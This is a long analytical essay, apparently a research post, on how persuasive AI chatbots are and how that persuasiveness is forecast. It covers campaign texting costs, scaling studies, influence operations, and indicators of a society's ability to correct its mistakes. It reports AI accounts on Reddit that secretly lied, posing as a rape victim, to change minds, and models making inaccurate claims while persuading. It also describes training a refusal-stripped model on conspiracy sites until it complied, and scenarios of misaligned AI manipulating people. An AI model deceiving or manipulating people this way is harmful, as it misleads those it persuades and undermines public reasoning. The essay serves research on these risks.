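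A campaign can have a low cost per vote and still win very few votes. The cost per vote is roughly the cost of one conversation divided by how much that conversation raises the chance that the person supports the campaign. Suppose a text costs 3 cents, 1.7% of recipients reply, and 15% of those who reply have a substantial conversation. The campaign then needs about 390 texts, or $12, for each such conversation. If one conversation in ten wins a vote, each vote costs about $118. Texting a million voters would cost $30,000 and win about 255 votes. After texting everyone on its list, the campaign can't buy more votes at that price, but it can show people another advertisement, which they see without having to reply.

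Models have improved since the original cost estimate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In the example, a chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost to $59 and win 510 votes, but it would have no effect on the 98% of recipients who never reply.

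### Texts, advertisements and telephone calls

American campaigns tried this kind of texting before the midterm elections of November 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Many of these are meant to find out what voters care about and only some are meant to change their minds, so the number of conversations overstates the amount of persuasion. One supplier, Convos, sends out mass texts and then answers questions with a model trained on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Recipients can text the number again at any time during the campaign (Deseret News, 2026).

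In a campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, but 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted. An hour of texting may include long pauses, so it isn't necessarily more intensive than a 14-minute chat in an experiment. These figures measure attention, and without a comparison group they cannot show whether the chatbot changed anyone's vote.

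Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that voters receive so many political texts that many have begun to ignore them. The entrepreneur behind the product said some people were reluctant to talk to an AI, while others replied more readily when told that it was one. He described this as anecdotal. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes the co-chief executive of Scale to Win, a firm that organises and raises funds for progressives, as saying that the risks of generative AI outweigh the benefits. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

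Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Tadepalli argues that this had no visible effect, because Republicans did about 90% of the spending and polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence. AI can make an advertisement cheaper without making it more persuasive, and an advertisement cannot answer the viewer's objections. Polls also miss for many reasons, including errors about who will vote. If the advertisements won Republicans half a point, the polls might have underestimated Democrats by four and a half points without them. The results do count against an effect large enough to outweigh everything else that influenced the races.

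AI phone calls could reach people who would never type out a political argument. A team led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University tested them in *The Sound of Persuasion*, published in *PNAS*. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, says the team recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025 and asked their views on spending on defence and aid to the poor. An AI system then called each person and argued for one side on one of the two issues. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that the calls lasted two or three minutes, that GPT-4o generated the words, and that people's attitudes moved on average towards the side the AI argued.

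The researchers mainly tested whether a male or female voice was more persuasive and found no overall difference. Opinions moved more on defence than on aid to the poor. Female-sounding voices were less persuasive when used to argue for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, although the Russian report describes this as a small result from an exploratory analysis. The participants had joined a survey panel and knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, which limits what the experiment can add to an exposure estimate. It shows that a short call can persuade the people who take it, but not how many strangers would answer a call from an unknown number and stay on the line.

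### Influence operations

Foreign propagandists have less reason than campaigns to worry about disclosure rules or offending voters. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. The first report described five operations. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's content spreads beyond where it began. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

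The scale measures spread, not changes in opinion. A story could spread widely because people were mocking it, or persuade a few important readers without spreading far. Low spread does limit most routes to mass persuasion, so it is good evidence that those five operations failed. Their low spread is poor evidence about later operations, which can use much better models. OpenAI reported further Russian and Iranian operations in October 2026. Such reports show that states keep trying, but they cover only operations that somebody caught, and operations that attract attention may be easier to catch. To measure an effect on opinion, researchers would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

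The same gap between volume and effect appears in lobbying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess about anonymous one-line posts, but nobody has measured their effect.

### Why so little is visible

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to stop someone from closing the door. Simon also calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The field experiment supports both accounts, since the assistant had trouble finding openings to persuade people and had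 little effect when it found one.

Tadepalli also concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. The exposure calculation suggests a narrower conclusion, that too few voters have long conversations with chatbots for the effect to be noticeable in an election result, even if the chatbots are as persuasive with those voters as they are in experiments. If 340 of every 100,000 targeted voters have a long conversation, and every such conversation works as well as the open one about basic income, the campaign gains 71 votes, or 0.07 percentage points.

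Only small effects could therefore plausibly go undetected, since an effect of several points on a national vote would be hard to miss in every poll, survey and campaign report. To measure the effect of its own texts, a campaign could compare people who had replied and agreed to continue, giving some the persuasive chatbot and others a neutral one. This would work better than randomly leaving out a tenth of its list and surveying both groups afterwards, because with so few conversations the expected difference would be too small for any affordable survey to detect.

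It may also be too early to see much persuasion. AI texting was still an experiment for most campaigns in 2026, and Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives. If they are right, the share of conversations about elections should rise from one election to the next. Reply rates to campaign texts could fall, however, as voters get texts from more campaigns and lose patience.

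The best example of effective covert persuasion outside a survey comes from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there using GPT-4o, and Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Researchers following ordinary ethical rules cannot test such tactics, so their experiments may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. But people post on that forum because they want someone to argue with them, and most persuasion elsewhere fails because people are unwilling to engage.

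### Engagement and the long-term assistant

Karnofsky has argued that companies will mostly optimise AI for engagement, meaning how much people use it, because persuasion is harder to measure and to fund. A company can see within seconds whether a user has replied and within days whether they have come back, and it can make money from that use through subscriptions or advertising. It would have to run a survey and wait to learn whether the user had changed their mind about, say, a tariff, and it would need a customer willing to pay for the answer. Companies also have a reason to avoid persuasion, because users in the field experiment liked the assistant a little less when it tried to persuade them.

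The argument is strongest for political opinions. Campaigns have plenty of money for changing votes, but the ballot is secret and elections are years apart, so it is hard to learn which conversations worked. Purchases, donations and petition signatures, by contrast, are as easy to record as clicks. Sellers will also pay for purchases, so companies have both the data and the money to train chatbots that sell. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot, which got 61% of readers to choose a promoted book, needed only an instruction.

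Engagement also creates the conditions for later persuasion. A company that spends years making its assistant pleasant and indispensable gains more users and more chances to influence them, even if it has no political aims at the time. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo imagined chatbots trained first to keep users engaged and later to persuade them. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, also takes the risk from persuasive technology seriously, including in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense.

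*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme scenario, in which AI targets a person, their allies and constituents, and nearly everything they read. The exposure calculation would then give too low a figure, because it treats each conversation as separate. Someone who rejects a chatbot's argument may accept it after hearing it from three friends the chatbot has persuaded.

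There is little evidence yet on whether years with one assistant make people easier to persuade. In the field experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect, but they were unlikely to detect any. If the effect had built up steadily to 0.034 SD, it would have been 0.017 SD at the halfway point, about the size of the standard error. Eight weeks of data are also too little to show how large the effect would become over years. It would exceed 1 SD after five years if it added another 0.034 SD every eight weeks and never faded, but it would still be 0.034 SD if it leveled off immediately.

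## Projecting how persuasive AI will become

An exposure calculation for a 2030 election requires an estimate of how persuasive the models in use then will be. Nobody can measure that yet, so forecasters fit a trend to results from models that researchers have tested and extend it. The projection depends a good deal on which variable they plot persuasion against.

### Compute, release date or capability

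The obvious variables for forecasting how persuasive AI will become are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model), release date, and general capability as scored on standard tests. Forecasts can differ widely depending on which is used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which took about the same compute to train. The older version moved opinions by 8.62 points on a 0–100 scale and the newer one by 11.76. Grok-3, with about twelve times as much compute, moved them by 9.05.

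Plotting the older GPT-4o and Grok-3 against compute gives a gain of 0.4 points for each tenfold increase. The two versions of GPT-4o, plotted against release date, show a gain of almost 5 points a year. If that trend continued, the effect would reach about 35 points by the start of 2030.

Projections based on compute leave out the effect of whatever developers do to a model after its general training, which is probably the only difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Projections based on release date include every kind of progress, but they assume that developers will keep finding improvements at the same rate. If the data come from different experiments, they also can't separate the effect of better models from that of easier issues or more persuadable participants.

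A forecast based on general capability depends on which test is used to measure it. Chen, Kalla and Le report that between June 2024 and December 2025, leading models' scores rose from 54% to 93% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and from 1% to 41% on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). Suppose persuasion rose by 3 points over the same period. Extending a straight line to a perfect score predicts another half a point of persuasion using GPQA, where models have only 7 points left to gain, but another 4.4 points using FrontierMath, where they have 59.

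### Model size in messages and conversations

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. In the spring of 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of ten policies. Some first read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of 24 models, while a control group read nothing. Twenty-two of the models were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave all 22 the same training in following instructions. The other two models were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

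A model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), so a tenfold increase added 1.26 × ln 10, or 2.9 points. Returns diminish because each further 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters. Going from 7 to 70 billion takes an extra 63 billion, and the next tenfold increase takes an extra 630 billion. The two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion.

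Even this line may overestimate how persuasive very large models will be. The researchers also tried other curves, and the best fit was an S-shaped one that flattens at the top. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points, and the original line predicts 5.8. But when the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average errors were similar, at 1.40 for the S-shaped curve, 1.47 for the line and 1.51 for the power law. Statistical measures of overall fit favoured the S-shaped curve more clearly, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

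The flattening may have occurred because much of the benefit of size came from learning to do the task at all. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Small models often failed, while the commercial models always passed and so had no room to improve on this score. After adjusting for the score, model size no longer clearly predicted persuasion.

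The *Levers* study tested conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. In its three experiments, 42,357 British people took part a total of 76,977 times, and the experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13) for every tenfold increase in training compute. The increase was 1.83 points among open models with identical further training, and 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had trained in their own ways.

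One paper's headline is diminishing returns and the other's is a reliable gain from scale, but their main results are similar. Both papers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of scale, so each further gain of the same size requires another tenfold increase in scale. The slope for single messages is measured against parameters and the slope for conversations against compute, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer increases both in proportion, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters. The slope for single messages is then 1.26 × ln 3.2, or about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 1.59 for conversations.

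The two studies differ in the shape of the trend. In conversations, a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. Format may explain the difference. A capable model can do little more in 200 words than make a coherent case, but in a conversation it can also answer objections and add evidence. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points with a written message and by 3.6 points more in conversation. But neither study found a clear gain in persuasiveness from size among the commercial models at the top of the range, which matter most for a forecast.

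### Training and instructions

Persuasion post-training, extra training aimed at making a model more persuasive, could raise the effect without a larger model. *Levers* used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would move the persuadee. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama models and made the smaller one (8 billion parameters) at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

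The reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. The researchers consider these gains a lower limit because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model details about the person it was trying to persuade added only 0.43 points. The instructions that worked best also led models to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately.

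The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims, of which 78% were accurate, under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why these models persuade people, since instructing a Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that try to use more facts probably get more of them wrong.

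The researchers also estimated the effect of a persuader that combined the best model, instructions and training. The effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

### Newer models

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned Americans to talk with one of four chatbots or watch a campaign-style video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, had found no clear difference between chatbots and such videos, so the newer models seem to have become more persuasive. But talking to the chatbots took more time and attention than watching a video, so the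 comparison does not isolate the quality of the arguments.

In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models from three of the four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the stated position of 18.7% of participants, net of the control group, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The August and November results can't safely be read as a trend, because Grok 4 was tested both times and its effect fell from about 15 points to 12. It fell most likely because the chatbots argued for one fixed side of each issue in August, but against whatever the participant already thought in November.

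Grok can still serve as a baseline. Claude's lead over Grok on raising the minimum wage grew from 3.2 points with the August model to 6.0 with the November one. The standard error of that 2.8-point increase is up to 2.6 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. If researchers included the same old model in every new experiment, they would eventually have a trend worth extrapolating.

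The instruction to use information, which worked well in the *Levers* study, gave no overall advantage here. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive in November but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A forecaster who tested GPT-5 only with the instruction that had suited earlier models would have missed almost half of its persuasive ability. In the transcripts, urging people to take a specific action correlated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers did not. These correlations don't establish what changed people's opinions, because a model may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone it has already persuaded.

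Training methods do not transfer reliably between settings either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals another developer had largely removed. It still declined to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it comply. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had shifted people's views more. They had 835 Americans read either neutral texts or texts on ten issues written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages.

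Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 SD compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the true gain could still be worthwhile. These results are almost the reverse of those in the *Levers* study, where imitation added nothing but choosing replies by predicted effect helped. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The Llama models in *Levers* could already hold a sensible conversation, whereas this one had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so persuasive examples may mainly have taught it to argue the assigned point.

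GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the single-message study, where GPT-4-Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis. The experiment is further evidence that cheap training can make a small model more persuasive, but it is a poor basis for estimating how fast the best models will improve.

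### An extrapolation worked through

The *Levers* study puts the effect of a leading model of May 2025 at 10.6 points. With the overall slope, the forecast for a model trained on *k* times as much compute is

effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀ *k*.

Ten times the compute gives 12.2 points. A hundred times gives 13.8, with a range of 12.7 to 14.9 based on the interval for the slope (1.07 to 2.13).

That range is for the trend line, but individual models fall above or below it. The four commercial models in the study's last experiment had effects of 8.62, 9.05, 10.51 and 11.76 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The slope's standard error is 0.27, which becomes 0.54 after two tenfold increases. Combining the two gives √(1.4² + 0.54²), or 1.5 points, so a rough 95% range for one new model is 10.8 to 16.8. Measuring the slope perfectly would barely narrow this range, because most of the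 uncertainty comes from differences between models.

Putting a date on the projection also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. If the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, it will have increased a hundredfold after 3.3 years, in the second half of 2028. If it only doubles each year, the same increase will take until the beginning of 2032. The researchers say it is unclear how long investment in computing can sustain this growth.

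The choice of slope matters at least as much. The estimated slope was 0.32 for models that their developers had trained extensively, which are the ones people use. At that slope, a hundredfold increase in compute adds only 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 3.7. But the newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, as much as the main trend line predicts from 160 times the compute. And a persuader who combined every method available in 2025 could already achieve 15.9 points, slightly more than the line predicts for an ordinary model with a thousand times the compute.

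AI's effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two of the later experiments against debaters, but two differences in the experiments could account for the whole increase without faster progress. The debaters had chosen issues they expected to argue well, and the AI had instructions to provide information, which added more than 2 points in the *Levers* study.

Any gain would also fade. If about 40% of it remains after a month, as in that study, 3.2 extra points on the day of the conversation would shrink to 1.3.

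### What if the effect levels off?

An opinion scale ends at 100, so the effect cannot rise forever. The table compares the straight line with three ways the effect could fall below it. The second row assumes that average opinion starts at 50 and follows a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches 100. The third assumes that no conversation can move average opinion by more than 16 points, and that each tenfold increase in compute closes 29% of the remaining distance to that limit. The last assumes that people learn to discount persuaders and move half as far as they otherwise would.

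| Assumption | Effect with 100 times the compute | Effect with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.8 points | 17.0 points |
| The scale ends at 100 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| No effect can exceed 16 points | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| People discount persuaders by half | 6.9 | 8.5 |

The end of the scale barely affects the forecast, because average opinion is still far from it. A ceiling of 16 points matters eventually, but after a hundredfold increase in compute it lowers the forecast by only half a point, much less than the typical difference between models. Experimental results could therefore follow a straight line for years without revealing that a ceiling is close. Discounting has by far the largest effect. If people came to discount persuaders by half, the loss would more than cancel the gain from four tenfold increases in compute.

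The evidence on discounting is mixed. People's views shifted about half as much when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed them a chatbot's persuasive instructions, but simply labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference. Believing that a persuader is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model, which some believed was an AI and others believed was a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI's opinions as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

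These were low-stakes questions, and people may argue harder about a tax or a war. Attitudes to AI could also change after a scandal. For now, the results suggest that people discount a persuader whose aim they know, and that they can't tell the aim from the word "AI" alone.

Limited attention is a more immediate constraint. AI's advantage over debaters seems to come largely from the amount of information it provides, since the advantage disappeared when the AI was limited to human speed and length. If the number of claims explains the whole 4.2-point gap between the fast and slow AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. But the fast AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Reading twice as many at 240 words a minute would take 16 minutes, which is longer than the median conversation lasted, even without counting the persuadee's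 typing time.

An AI could pack more claims into fewer words, but readers would still have to take them in. It also can't gain much by writing faster, since it already replies almost at once. Further gains from making more claims would depend on people agreeing to longer conversations, which would mean more exposure to the AI.

The same result also counts against a ceiling. When limited to human speed and length, AI only matched the coached debaters, so there is no evidence that it has reached the limit of how persuasive a given number of words can be. It might learn to choose better claims or put them in a better order. Estimated ceilings have also depended on the format. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated a limit of about 12 points for single messages from models with no special training in persuasion, and AI has since exceeded that in conversation.

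### How hard is it to find the best argument?

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats the choice of argument as a mathematical problem. A persuader has a list of true facts and must decide whether any selection from it would bring someone's belief in a claim to a certain level, say 80%. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so the persuader cannot just pick the ones that sound best separately. In the invented city, "traffic fell by a fifth after another city introduced a charge" supports introducing the charge. Adding "that city opened a metro line in the same year" weakens the case, and adding "the metro opened after traffic had fallen" restores it.

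With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed selection can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find one that works quickly. The proof shows that a quick method for solving every such persuasion problem could also quickly solve the "exact cover" problem, which is already known to be NP-complete. That problem asks whether some of the sets in a given collection together include every item exactly once.

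If an AI had to try every possible selection of facts, each extra fact would double the work, so a thousand times the compute would let it handle only about ten more facts. That resembles the diminishing returns in the experiments, but this may be a coincidence. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz notes that others are easy. For example, if each fact is an independent measurement and the persuader wants to make an average look high, it can simply pick the highest measurements. An AI also only needs a better selection than its rivals have found, not the best possible one.

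The result concerns how hard it is to find an argument, so it does not limit how far opinions can move. It could even favour a persuader with a lot of compute, because the persuadee can easily follow a well-chosen set of facts but may struggle to work out which omitted facts would have led to the opposite conclusion. The model also assumes that persuadees take the facts at face value. Someone who asks why the persuader chose those facts would be harder to persuade.

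These arguments make it plausible that the effect of a single text conversation has a limit, but nobody has found where it is. A forecaster could reasonably expect the effect to grow by a few more points by 2030 and still allow for a jump of similar size from a new training method. There is much less evidence about voice, video or relationships lasting years, so forecasters should not apply a limit found in text chats to them.

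### Altman's prediction

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what "superhuman" means.

If superhuman persuasion means changing opinions more than expert humans do in a text conversation, the prediction that AI would achieve it before superhuman general intelligence has come true. The models that beat champion debaters and professional canvassers were not superhuman at intellectual work in general. Speed counts as part of persuasive ability in this sense because a persuader can use it in any text chat, even if the models won mainly by writing faster and at greater length.

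In a broader sense, the prediction has not come true yet. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman persuasion" for systems that are meaningfully better, in several important respects, than the best human comedians, diplomats and politicians, and estimates that current AI is well below that level. The prediction could still come true, because superhuman general intelligence has not arrived either. It is also hard to refute, because if general intelligence includes persuasion, an AI that surpasses people at everything will have surpassed them at persuasion by then.

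The lack of visible persuasion outside experiments, which Tadepalli emphasises, matters for forecasts of social effects but doesn't refute a prediction about ability.

Altman also suggested that persuasion would come early, but the record supports this part of his prediction less well. AI usually surpasses people at some tasks before others. Persuasion in text chats arrived before general superintelligence, but there is little sign that it arrived ahead of other specialised skills. Chess programs beat the world champion decades ago, and Chen, Kalla and Le describe the models of late 2025 as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding as well.

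## Tracking a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes

A large shift in opinion doesn't necessarily bring a society closer to a point of no return. Suppose AI persuasion raises support for the invented city's driving charge from 45% to 65%, the council introduces the charge, and two years later traffic counts show that it has only pushed cars into the suburbs. If residents and councillors accept the counts and repeal the charge, the city can still correct its mistakes. In a second city, opinion moves by only 2 points, but the council has stopped publishing traffic counts, and supporters of the charge dismiss anyone who asks for them. A survey experiment would measure much more persuasion in the first city, although the second is in more danger.

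Stable opinion does not show that a society can correct its mistakes, because people who ignore new evidence also have stable opinions. A forecaster needs to know how a society reacts to a problem it has not faced before.

### Epistemic responsiveness

Karnofsky called this ability "epistemic responsiveness" in March 2022, in the comment where he asked Kokotajlo for numbers. He meant how easily the key parts of a society can be brought to recognise and handle a tricky new problem. These parts need not include most voters. For example, a society has responded well if its regulators and companies deal with a dangerous chemical that few people have heard of.

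Karnofsky guessed that a chart of epistemic responsiveness since the dawn of civilisation would look "pretty chaotic", with very high and very low periods. He thought it would be very hard to predict how any particular technology would affect responsiveness. Persuasive AI could raise or lower it, depending partly on who had the best systems and how they used them. He also distrusted the common feeling that public reasoning is in decline, because people readily imagine golden ages and 2021 looked to him like a fairly good year by historical standards.

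Kokotajlo agreed about the chaotic chart but objected to giving up on prediction when "we haven't even tried". He argued that propaganda and censorship reduce responsiveness, and that both were becoming much cheaper and more effective while no opposing force seemed to be growing. He expected big data to drive most of the improvement in these techniques, with AI helping mainly by making censorship cheap.

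Kokotajlo's argument predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and it assumes that nothing counteracts it. That assumption looks weaker now that chatbots can debunk conspiracy theories, though nobody has shown that the two effects are equal. He also gave a reason to distrust some obvious indicators. He wrote that most propaganda is true and that political extremists tend to be better informed than other people. Scores on a current affairs quiz could therefore rise while responsiveness fell. Asking people to assess themselves would not help, because nearly everyone thinks they can see through propaganda.

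### News and advice from AI

The easiest indicator to collect is the share of people who get news or advice from AI. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, across six countries, more people use AI weekly for advice (20%) than for news (9%).

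These figures depend on the question asked. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% worldwide, but Press Gazette notes that the same survey showed no rise in the United States, where Pew found a large one. Pew's "at least sometimes" may include people who ask a chatbot about the news once a month. Both surveys leave out people who come across AI without looking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes.

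Even a perfect count of users would not measure dependence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power. Nor do people who use chatbots for news necessarily depend on them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 18% of the most avid news followers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who checked the news once a day. Someone who reads three newspapers and then questions a chatbot about them counts the same as someone who reads only the chatbot's summary.

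### Reliance on one assistant, and control over models

If everyone in a society consults the same assistant, they could all make the same mistake at once. In 2025, 34% of people in six countries used generative AI every week and 22% used ChatGPT, according to the Social Science Research Council. About two-thirds of weekly users therefore used ChatGPT, but many of them may have used other assistants too. A more informative survey would ask people what else they consulted the last time an assistant's answer mattered to them.

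Concentration of control concerns the companies behind the assistants. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of market shares. Ten assistants with equal shares score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and two score 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. But if the ten assistants run on models from two companies, five each, the score should be 0.5, because either company could alter half of all answers. Another way to look at concentration is to ask people which assistants they trust. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 18% Gemini.

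Ten companies could train on the same material and reproduce the same errors, so a low score would not guarantee independent answers. A high score is less worrying if outsiders can read a model's instructions and test its answers.

### Trust in AI and other sources

Worldwide, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots trust news from them. But people may depend on AI more for convenience than because they trust it. Simon reports that 64% of users chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it, while only 21% chose greater reliability.

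More trust is an improvement only if people trust the accurate answers. Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This may be because chatbots make a lot of mistakes or because their users are good at noticing them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing people correct and incorrect answers and comparing how much they trust each.

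Another sign of healthy trust is checking the source. In one survey, nearly half of the people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* makes them look less careful by comparing the 44% of users who trust AI news with the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked through to verify the news. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so browsing records would be better evidence.

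### Hearing the other side and leaving an ideology

The share of people who read sources they disagree with is harder to find. The nearest figure in the Reuters Institute's survey is the 35% of chatbot news users who want stories compiled from different outlets, but those outlets might all agree. Counting visits to opposing websites could also mislead, since visits could fall because people were getting the other side's case from AI summaries. A more direct test would offer people an opposing article, record who opened it, and ask them to restate its argument in terms its supporters would accept.

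Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) describes how AI could reduce this willingness without persuading anyone of anything new. People might ask their assistants to shield them from arguments for views they find reprehensible, including some that are correct, and communities might pressure their members to do the same. Such people would be hard to persuade in survey experiments, so a forecaster who looked only at persuasive effects would mistake their resistance for a good sign.

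The rate at which people leave an ideology is the share of its followers at the start of a year who have abandoned it by the end. Opinion polls usually report only total support. If 20% of the country supports a movement in both 2027 and 2028, a quarter of its followers may have left while as many others joined, or nobody may have joined or left. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time. There is no established rate for ideologies that people adopted through AI.

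The average rate could also be misleading. Karnofsky thought most persuasion either immersed people in a committed community or got nearly indifferent people to do something easy, such as vote or post online. Casual supporters could come and go every year while hardly anyone left the committed core. Some of those who did leave might have moved to a more extreme group.

### How quickly institutions respond

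The speed of institutional response comes closest to what Karnofsky had in mind. It could be measured as the time from the first well-documented warning about a problem to an effective correction. No standard series of this kind exists, and a simple average could be misleading. Suppose a government fixes six easy problems in 6 months each and four hard ones in 24 months each, for an average of 13.2 months. If it later gives up on the hard problems, the average falls to 6 months, and the government appears about twice as fast. The share of known problems fixed within two years would show the decline, falling from 100% to 60%.

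Researchers could also run drills. *A few quick thoughts* suggests sending the people who oversee an AI system cases they should flag, to see whether they are rubber-stamping its decisions. A commenter replied that such drills mostly catch the failures their designers expect. They can also miss an official who notices a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. That would depend on keeping people who have the necessary expertise and know the institution. A government department could have qualified staff and still be unable to do this if none of them had made such decisions without AI for years.

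### Handing judgement to a chatbot

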